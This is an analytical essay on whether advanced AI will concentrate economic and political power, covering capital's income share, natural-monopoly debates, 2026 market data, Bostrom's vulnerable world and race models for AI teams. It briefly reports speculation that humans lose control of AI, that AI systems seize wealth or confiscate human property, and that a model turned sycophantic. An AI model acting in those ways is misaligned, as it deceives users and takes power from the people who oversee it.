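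Albrecht argues that rapid technical progress also raises the return that investors need. Owners of AI chips lose money when better chips come out, even if the old ones still work. He thinks such hardware could plausibly lose 30 per cent of its value a year, mostly through obsolescence. With another 3 per cent to compensate them for waiting, investors would need a return of 33 per cent a year indefinitely, at every level of capital.

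This obstacle is weaker than it looks, because the 33 per cent is a percentage of the machine's price, and machines become obsolete because the same capability gets cheaper. If the price falls by a quarter each year, after five years it is about 24 per cent of the original, and an investor would need to earn only about 8 per cent of the original price to meet the same 33 per cent requirement. If technology stopped improving, machines would also stop becoming obsolete, and the cheap ones would remain.

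Scarce land or energy could be a stronger limit on machines. Trammell and Patel say that about 5 per cent of income now goes to natural resources, but that this share would presumably rise to 100 per cent if robot factories and solar panels filled the world. Albrecht is right that such shortages could stop machine owners from taking all the income, but the money would go to whoever owned the land, so workers wouldn't necessarily benefit.

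Albrecht's reply is strongest against the claim that "approximately everything" will belong to a few. Much of the concern about power remains, because even a rise in capital's share of national income to 70 per cent would be a drastic change. If Americans owned all capital as unequally as they own public shares, the top 1 per cent would collect about 18 per cent of national income from capital when capital's share was one third, and about 38 per cent when it was 70 per cent. The real numbers would be lower, since ordinary families own a good deal of housing.

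Albrecht also doubts the proposed remedy, a tax on capital income. If savers insist on 4 per cent after tax, a 50 per cent tax means capital must earn 8 per cent before tax. Savers would cut back until machines were scarce enough to earn that much, and wages would fall because workers had less equipment. An international agreement could stop owners from moving capital abroad, but it couldn't make them save. Albrecht argues that the easy accumulation of capital behind the forecast of inequality would also make the tax hurt workers.

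Trammell and Patel agree that a capital tax would slow growth more than it does today, but they would accept that. Governments could also give the revenue to people whose wages had fallen, and those payments would matter more as wages became a smaller part of income. Albrecht's objection is therefore most serious for the years when most people still live on their wages.

In a January 2026 addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel acknowledged that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would avoid the damage to saving. But it would let ownership keep concentrating. A government that cares only about living standards might choose this tax, while one that fears the power of a few owners would have a reason to tax capital itself.

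### Work that people want other people to do

Labour might also keep its value because customers prefer human workers. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues this in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, published in January 2026. He points out that farming employed 81 per cent of Americans in 1810 and about 1 per cent two centuries later, while people moved into jobs that nobody could have imagined. He expects people to keep paying other people for art, company and entertainment.

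The idea is stronger than it may sound, as Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows with a simple model. A person's satisfaction is

$$u = 10\left(1-e^{-K}\right) + \left(1-e^{-L}\right)$$

where *K* now stands for machine-made goods and *L* for human-made ones. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and people only one. Yet if machine-made goods keep multiplying while human work stays scarce, spending on human work approaches 100 per cent of the total. Once someone has nearly all the satisfaction that machines can give, another doubling of machine-made goods is worth almost nothing, and a concert ticket is still worth something.

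Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero in the long run, because people keep inventing new products to spend money on. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers, but this would have missed new goods such as cars and telephones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth now, because competitors introduced many other drinks. AI systems could invent new products much faster than people have.

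People also have limited time to watch performances, so if machine-made ones became vastly better, some people might not go to a human one even if it were free. Some wants may never be satisfied. An army will want more equipment as long as its rivals are getting more, and a philanthropist who values creating happy artificial minds could spend any amount of capital on them.

But performers may be the wrong example. In the interview with Patel, the case for human work extends to jobs that machines could mostly take over. AI might handle a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis while patients still paid more for a person to give them the news. The interview also describes an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more if a person had made it, but valued the human-made print much less when they learned there were 500 copies. The number of copies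 did not affect how much they valued AI-made prints.

The result supports Thompson, but only for goods that give the buyer some connection with the maker. Nobody knows how much of future spending would go to such goods, and Trammell himself says the outcome could go either way. Even if labour kept a substantial share, a few star entertainers might collect most of it.

### Would anyone still respect the owners' claims?

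Thompson also finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything yet remains under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of it. If they did get a world of abundance, he expects their ideas about property would change considerably, and he asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone could have whatever they wanted.

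Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, gives a historical reason to doubt that today's owners would keep control. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital was mostly farmland. Industry changed what counted as capital, and landowners gradually lost control. Today's rich could likewise end up owning the wrong assets. But industrialists took the landowners' place, so a change in the form of capital may only replace one set of owners with another. If Trammell and Patel are right that full automation leaves newcomers no way to rise, whoever owned the right assets at that point might be much harder to displace.

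Trammell and Patel's essay assumes, without defending the claim, that property law will survive. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi accepts that extreme inequality follows from their premises, but lists several that they leave unstated: people must remain the main owners of capital, they must be able to make sensible decisions in a world of much cleverer machines, and others must respect their property however large it grows. He thinks AI systems would be more likely to end up with the wealth, since they would be the best investors and someone may let them own things.

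Giving AI systems property might also protect human owners. Assadi thinks that AI systems with their own property would be reluctant to undermine property rights in general (Filan, 2026, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*). Zvi is unconvinced. Rulers have often confiscated the wealth of rich but politically weak groups while leaving other people's property alone, and AI systems could do the same to humans.

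Trammell and Patel don't entirely agree on whether abundance would make extreme inequality acceptable, and their views leave open who would make the decisions. According to Zvi, Patel thinks it would be hard to justify letting the heirs of Google's co-founder Larry Page own galaxies, even if everyone else had an income of $10 million a year. Trammell guesses that for most people, long lives and a huge supply of wonderful goods would outweigh any jealousy.

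Thompson's doubt about the law is a serious problem for any forecast that today's shareholders will rule for centuries. It is less reassuring to people worried about concentrated power, because if courts stopped enforcing property claims, control would pass to whoever commanded the most capable AI systems and the armed forces, or to the systems themselves.

### From income to control

Capital could take most of the world's income even if AI companies competed fiercely. Suppose a hundred companies sold equally good AI and none could charge more than its costs. Customers would still pay for chips, power stations and buildings, and for the return that investors require, so most of their money would go to owners. Competition removes only the profit above that return. The formula for the capital share already assumes competitive markets.

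AI developers might not gain the most from AI. Trammell and Patel note that railway companies received only a small part of the growth that railways made possible, and that most of it went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried. A large market share also doesn't guarantee a large share of income. Two private firms grow 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, but this has almost no effect on how the country's income is divided.

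Receiving most of the income is also different from being in control. A billionaire can't levy taxes or command an army, and a government that can do both can take the billionaire's money. Wealth becomes political power when its owners use it for purposes such as influencing elections, bribing officials or buying the news media. The investor Paul Graham lists these three methods in a passage Zvi quotes.

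Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier after full automation, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than earnings. Trammell has suggested elsewhere that full automation could lead to enough redistribution to reduce income inequality.

Owners could resist a tax by moving their money. At a 5 per cent return, an investor who stopped reinvesting in a high-tax country would need about a decade to have twice as much capital in a low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At a 100 per cent return, it would take a year. The low-tax country might then outgrow the rest of the world and become too strong for other governments to punish. Trammell and Patel think this would make an international tax very hard to arrange.

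They also disagree with the argument, central to *The Intelligence Curse* and *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people whose work nobody needs will lose their political influence. They think ordinary people could keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, but warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default. One reader replied that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that such a state would have strong reasons to disarm its citizens.

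Governments could avoid private concentration by owning all the capital and dividing the income equally. Trammell and Patel mention this arrangement and think it might be more efficient. The capital share would be 100 per cent and incomes would be equal, but whoever ran the state would control all the machines.

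## The view that competition will spread AI's power

People who expect competition to spread AI's power think rivals will match each advance within months and prices will keep falling. They are replying to the claim that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could.

Economists express this as a condition on costs. If *C* is the cost of producing a given quantity, the market is a natural monopoly when

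$$C(Q_1 + Q_2) < C(Q_1) + C(Q_2)$$

for every way of dividing the total between two firms. The usual cause is a large cost that a firm pays once, such as laying railway track, combined with a small cost for each extra customer. If two railways ran side by side and competed only on price, each would cut its fares towards the cost of carrying one more passenger, and neither would earn back what it spent on track.

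### Why AI might be a natural monopoly

The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, see the same structure in AI, where training a model is very expensive and using it to answer a question is cheap by comparison. They add that a popular product collects data from its users, which lets the first company in a market learn from its customers before its competitors have any. Better answers then attract more users, whose questions help improve the next version, until no competitor can catch up. In some fields, perhaps many, they expect only one or a few underlying models to emerge for each type of application.

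Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, also wrote that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. A year later, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4. In the revised version of the paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described competition so fierce that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, and said only that economies of scale "may create a tendency" towards concentration.

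Their revised argument depends on whether spending on computation for the largest training runs grows faster than the market. That spending had been roughly tripling every year, so a market of any given size could support fewer and fewer developers. But the market was growing too, and Korinek and Vipra didn't know whether it would keep up. They also worried that AI would repeat the history of digital platforms, where many companies lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors could charge what they liked. Customers' reluctance to switch would help the survivors. Korinek and Vipra gave user data much less weight than Narechania and Sitaraman did, because it wasn't the main source of improvement.

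### Goldstein and Salib's reply

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reject the concentration-of-power argument altogether. Their paper, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), begins in 2017, when Google had the money, the computers and the newly invented transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google looked like the obvious future monopolist, but two start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, overtook it.

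They then argue that training costs are small next to the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the cost of running OpenAI's models for its users at around $5 billion, and its expected 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. On those numbers, one firm could serve the market for $6 billion, while two firms splitting it would together spend $7 billion, about 17 per cent more.

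Strictly speaking, that still meets the definition of a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib point out that when a factory reaches full capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one just as cheaply. But a developer can copy a trained model onto more chips without training it again, so a second developer's training cost is always an added expense. Their better point is that customers may think this expense is worth paying. One model might write better code while another has a manner that people prefer, and many customers would pay for both.

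The $1 billion also leaves out most of what a leading developer spends on research. OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development and $3.5 billion on delivering its products in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese report on figures obtained by The Information (龙, 2026, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*). If a second company repeated all of that research to serve half of OpenAI's customers, total spending would rise by 71 per cent. Goldstein and Salib's case therefore depends on followers not having to repeat the leader's research.

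### What it costs to follow

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. That figure excludes the cost of the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this but reply that anyone can now repeat the result for about the same money.

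They give two reasons to expect more cases like it. The first is that better methods keep reducing the cost of training a model to a given standard. The research group Epoch AI estimates that this cost halves every eight months. If a leader spends $1 billion on a model, a follower who waits *t* months can match it for

$$\$1\text{ billion} \times 2^{-t/8}$$

Meanwhile, the leader keeps advancing. Goldstein and Salib cite another Epoch estimate, that the cost of the largest training runs doubles every eight months.

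| Months after release | Cost of matching the original model | Cost of the newest frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 8 | $500 million | $2 billion |
| 16 | $250 million | $4 billion |
| 24 | $125 million | $8 billion |

A follower with $250 million would match the original model after 16 months. The leader's next model, released in month 8, would cost $2 billion, and the same follower would need 24 months to match it. With a fixed budget, the follower would keep falling further behind. To stay 16 months behind, it would have to double its budget every eight months, though it would always need only a quarter of each model's original cost.

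Falling costs alone don't make it cheap to follow closely, either. Six months after release, matching the $1 billion model would still cost about $595 million. Goldstein and Salib say followers are only about six months behind and spend a fraction of the leader's budget, so something else must be helping them. DeepSeek also reported spending only about a third of what the formula predicts for V3. The model came about 21 months after GPT-4, which should have cut the cost from $100 million to about $16 million.

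Goldstein and Salib's second reason may account for some of the difference. A model's abilities improve with computation according to a power law, so each further improvement takes far more computation than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error is inversely proportional to computation raised to the power of 0.05. Halving the error would take about a million times as much computation, but a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation would have an error only 12 per cent higher. Followers could therefore compete with much less computation if customers would accept a slightly worse model.

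### Why user data matters less than it did

Until late 2024, developers improved their models mostly by training them on more and more human-written text. Since then, according to Goldstein and Salib, the most important method has been reinforcement learning. Engineers build a virtual environment of hard problems with checkable answers, the model attempts them many times, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Well-designed environments are the scarce input, and a company can build them without any customers. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became sycophantic.

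Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could become important again. An AI learning an electrician's trade, for example, might have to watch real jobs and direct a person's hands. Data from office work could become important sooner. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now account for 80 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. A company whose agents work inside thousands of businesses could learn a lot from what succeeds and fails there, if its customers let it keep the records.

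### Prices, market shares and margins in 2026

Prices have fallen, much as Goldstein and Salib would expect. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, both released in 2025. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of ability falls about 13-fold a year.

Market shares look less competitive. The figures below, from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), show how businesses divide their spending on direct access to models through an API, the interface that lets one program call another. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which has the largest share.

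| Developer | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. For the three named companies alone, this index rose from 2,770 to 4,067 in a year. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The leading AI labs' share of all business spending on using AI, including applications such as coding assistants, also rose, from 50 to 69 per cent. That spending grew from $33 billion to $177 billion over the same period, so other companies' revenue from it still more than tripled.

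The lead is much less secure than the index suggests. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models brought in 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, counting Microsoft's products built on them, and Anthropic was too small to list separately. Other measures from 2026 give a different order. In an August survey reported by Marshall (2026) in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, 162 companies named their main platform for building agents, and 33 per cent chose OpenAI's, 24 per cent Google's and 11 per cent Anthropic's. The same month, Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, described a shift back towards OpenAI in spending data from the corporate card company Ramp.

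Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rose from 11 to 19 per cent of American businesses' use in a year, but fell from 6 to 4 per cent of their spending because they are cheaper. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese article on Menlo's findings, gives an average price of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. Most businesses evidently think closed models are better and worth five times the price. Anthropic earned more than any competitor in July even though its tokens cost more than theirs, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*.

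A premium like that is some evidence of market power, the ability to hold prices above the competitive level, but the companies' profits are modest so far. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calculates an operating margin of 10 per cent, excluding shares given to employees and other non-cash costs. In the second quarter the company took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11 per cent. OpenAI kept 39 per cent of its first-quarter revenue after the cost of delivering its products, up from 33 per cent a year earlier, but its research spending led to an operating loss of $9.3 billion.

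Firms with large fixed costs have to charge more than the cost of serving one more customer, so the gap between OpenAI's prices and its running costs doesn't prove that it has a monopoly. Small profits don't rule out a future monopoly either. In Korinek and Vipra's account, digital platforms lost heavily at first and made monopoly profits after most of their competitors had left. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* argues that regulators have found no durable market power in several years of investigations. That weakens the claim that a monopoly already exists more than it weakens the prediction that one will form.

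### Innovation, market power and many attempts

Goldstein and Salib wouldn't necessarily want those profits to disappear. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work implies that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to push them to improve but not so much that they can't profit from what they invent. Patents grant a temporary monopoly for the same reason. A leading AI company can charge high prices for the few things only its newest model can do, until followers catch up and it has to improve again. Goldstein and Salib think today's level of concentration may be close to ideal.

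They therefore advise governments to leave market power in AI alone for now, although they support regulation of other dangers and want the gains spread widely. They particularly oppose regulating AI companies' prices and quality as if they were utilities, because even the leading experts disagree about which technical approach will work. Narechania and Sitaraman favour such rules, along with public alternatives and user-owned firms. They also warn that companies can use any delay to entrench themselves in the economy and politics. Waiting would avoid needless damage from early regulation if market power turns out to be temporary, but if Narechania and Sitaraman are right, the companies may be too strong to regulate by the time the evidence is clear.

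In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, the economic historian Frey (2025) makes a broader case for letting many organisations try different things. Frey thinks central coordination works well for refining a known technology but badly when nobody knows what will come next. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into space, but its centrally run microelectronics industry could not keep up with the experiments in Silicon Valley. Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones by 1980, but about two thirds of Japanese industrial research went into improving processes, and the country fell behind when the most valuable innovation moved to software.

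He sees the same danger today. In China, officials steer licences, credit and contracts towards politically reliable conglomerates, although firms with weaker connections, including DeepSeek, tend to be the most innovative. In the United States, contracts that stop employees from joining competitors slow the spread of know-how, and established companies lobby for rules that suit them.

If Frey is right, AI would progress more slowly if a government or company monopolised it. This would discourage capture only if the captor cared about progress or had a foreign rival ready to overtake it. Frey's history also suggests that a central project can succeed when the goal is clear, as it was for the Soviet space programme. If building transformative AI mostly means enlarging and refining existing systems, it may resemble that programme more than the invention of the personal computer.

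AI systems that do research could also make central control less stifling. A company running a million of them could pursue thousands of ideas at once, which used to require thousands of separate firms. But copies of one model may share the same blind spots, and the same few executives would choose which results to back.

### Chips, cloud computing and profits

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing, which they agree are considerably more concentrated than the market for models. Nvidia has 83 per cent of the AI chip market. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips, and three American companies dominate cloud computing.

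Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models can do much to break up the industry. Anyone can download one, but running it for millions of people takes chips and data centres, usually rented from one of the big cloud companies. Those companies also own or invest in model developers and could favour their own products. Barnett (2026) is less worried, because the big platforms compete with one another across the whole supply chain and with specialists in each part of it. Google, for example, now makes chips that compete with Nvidia's.

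The size of an AI workforce depends on hardware as much as on software. If everyone had the same model but one company had a hundred times as many chips as its nearest competitor, that company could run a hundred times as many copies. Equal access to models would remove the advantage of having cleverer AI, but not the advantage of running more copies.

Much of the money also goes to hardware. Anthropic has signed contracts worth $630 billion with suppliers of computing such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, roughly nine times its current annual revenue, and it can't cancel 70 per cent of that amount. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had promised cloud companies an estimated $665 billion. A new competitor at the frontier would need suppliers willing to build on a similar scale, and if an AI company's sales fell short, it would still owe the money.

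A thin profit margin may reveal little about ownership, as Goldstein and Salib's own picture of a competitive future shows. They imagine world output growing by 10 per cent a year and reaching $672 trillion by 2045. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, together about 6 per cent of world output. Competition holds their margins to 1 per cent, so each earns only $100 billion in profit, and most of the gains go to the rest of society. Goldstein and Salib think wealth might even become more equal than it is now.

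But the four companies would be spending $39.6 trillion a year, mostly on energy and computing. If, say, 30 per cent of that became income for the owners of chip factories, data centres and power stations, those owners would receive almost $12 trillion, about thirty times the AI companies' combined profit. Goldstein and Salib accept that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains, but the owners would receive this income even without a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib's scenario also limits AI companies' revenue to 6 per cent of the economy, far short of the full automation that worries Trammell and Patel.

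Cheap AI would still greatly benefit people who owned none of it. A small business could get legal advice it can't afford today, and a newspaper or court could use one company's AI to examine another's conduct. But access alone gives customers no share of the profits. Competition protects them mainly by letting them switch suppliers, which helps only if another supplier offers something nearly as good.

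### When a few months matter

For most customers, waiting a year for today's best model is a minor inconvenience, but the same delay would matter much more during an intelligence explosion. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that could turn a small lead into a large monopoly, as long as further progress doesn't become harder too quickly.

According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", is the core of the company's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on improvements in training continuing to reach followers. So far, researchers have spread these improvements by publishing papers and changing jobs. If AI systems inside one company made most of the discoveries, and the company neither published them nor sold its best model, followers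 would have much less to copy. A six-month delay would then be the time followers needed to match what the leader had chosen to release, and the leader's private systems could be much further ahead.

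## The view that control by a few would be safer

Some people would be relieved if one developer's private systems pulled far ahead, because they think the transition period will go better if a single actor, or a few that cooperate, controls the most capable AI. They expect that a sole developer would be more careful, that misuse would be rarer, and that a dominant power would have no equal to fight.

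The atomic bomb illustrates how fear of a rival can override caution. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Scientists on the Manhattan Project calculated that it wouldn't, and the first test confirmed this in 1945. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that they had instead found a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

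### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

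Suppose anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million might be willing to do so, whatever the punishment. Among eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000 potential attackers.

One argument for limiting a dangerous technology to a few holders is that the risk of catastrophe rises with their number. If each holder independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 10 per cent with a hundred holders and 63 per cent with a thousand. But Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a new weapon might need thousands of attackers to devastate civilisation, or only one. On that reasoning, restrictions on access help most when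 they are very tight.

Governments can be dangerous too. During the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because nuclear submarines were hard to find. If a new technology let whoever struck first destroy the other side's weapons, both sides would have reason to attack out of fear. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might create this situation. A strong enough world authority could forbid such attacks, and under his hypothesis that authority could be one superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He doubts that governments would negotiate a solution in time, since they lived with the danger of nuclear war for decades without abolishing the weapons.

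Stopping individuals would require surveillance. In Bostrom's most extreme example, everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones, and AI screens the recordings for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, this would cost about 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom recognises that despots could use such a system to prevent rebellion, and that a world government would create a single point of failure. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the protection would be worth these dangers.

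His argument suggests that the world might need the power to stop acts that nearly everyone opposes and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, but a monopoly on advanced AI would give its owner far more power than that. Dominance also can't prevent war between equals until one country has achieved it. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. But a country watching a rival pull ahead in AI couldn't count on such restraint, and might attack while it still could.

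### A race between AI teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the argument about caution into a mathematical model. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

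A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means differences in capability matter a lot and a team gains little by cutting corners.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

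$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

If μ = 2 and hostility is at its maximum, two teams would choose complete safety, but five would choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If hostility fell by half, the five teams would raise their safety level to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would drop to 20 per cent.

Armstrong and his co-authors also give formulas for teams that know more. With μ and *e* still at 2 and 1, these are the chances of disaster:

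| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when they need to gamble on safety. A team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by skimping on safety. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by more than that lead. The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, the level of hostility between teams. Any more caution would make it worthwhile for the second team to gamble. At maximum hostility (*e* = 1), a leader ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4.

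Adding teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, a larger field makes a strong team more likely to win, and strong teams take more care. With the importance of capability (μ) at 5 and hostility (*e*) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. When μ and *e* are both low, publishing every team's capability can also be safer than letting each team know only its own.

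### What the race model leaves out

A lone team in this model would always choose complete safety, because precautions only slow it down and it has nobody to beat. A real monopolist would still have bills to pay and impatient bosses, and it could be wrong about the dangers. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute to the explosion. A developer with no competitors has time to look for such mistakes, but there are no outsiders with the expertise to find them.

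In the model, the winner's AI also counts as a success if it does what the winner wants, however the winner treats everyone else. A dictator with perfectly reliable AI would therefore add nothing to the model's chance of disaster. People worried about capture fear such a dictator most, so the model can't show whether one developer would be better than several.

The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. If customers preferred safer products and could recognise them, competition might encourage precautions. Because the model assumes how companies behave, showing whether competition has made AI companies careless would require evidence of their actual conduct.

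In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought reality was close to the case in which no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now test one another's released models, though not what their rivals keep private, so the right-hand column is probably more realistic today. In that column, even two teams run a 42 per cent risk. A large lead or less hostility between teams would reduce the risk without a monopoly, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and sharing discoveries as well as merging teams.

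### Proposals for a single allied project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) compares three ways to build advanced AI: private companies, a national project, and a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading firms. He ranks the allied partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

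Belfield's main reason for expecting more caution is that the allies make up or control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so together they would have a clear lead and time to test their systems. Allies would also expect some say before they invested. He contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, whose funding the US government hid from Congress and even from the vice-president. A rival country would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because an American president would struggle to get several governments and companies to agree to one in secret. But Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions, leaving its allies to object or withdraw.

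A more recent plan would give the allies votes. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill drafts a treaty for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He bases it on Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

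MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly so that it can slow down during an intelligence explosion, when he thinks a pause of even a few months could be very valuable. He also wants to prevent any one country from controlling the result. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone, but major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five of the other eight founders to pass a major decision. It could also block any major decision, because everyone else combined would have only 48 per cent of the votes.

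The plan backs up its voting rules with physical and technical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch to turn the data centres off. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds agreed. These measures would make it harder for an American president to take over the project, but they might not work if the United States seized the data centres on its own soil before its partners could react.

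MacAskill favours the project only tentatively, and worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. Members would have to replace his interim treaty within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. The deadline would protect outsiders only if someone could still enforce it against the project.

### Racing to be the only one

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, also at Forethought, are more sceptical. Their best guess in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is that centralising would be "probably net bad", though they are very uncertain. Merging Western projects would end the competition between them, but it might intensify the race with China. China could merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the Western models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. If the US government had justified the merger as necessary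 to beat China, it might also find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment.

In the race model, if there are five teams, μ is 2, hostility is 0.5 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the chance of disaster is 45 per cent. If four of the teams merge and hostility stays the same, it falls to 23 per cent. If the merger doubles hostility, it falls only to 42 per cent. A more hostile race could therefore cancel most of the benefit of having fewer teams, although the calculation ignores any extra capability the merged team might have, which could give it a larger and safer lead.

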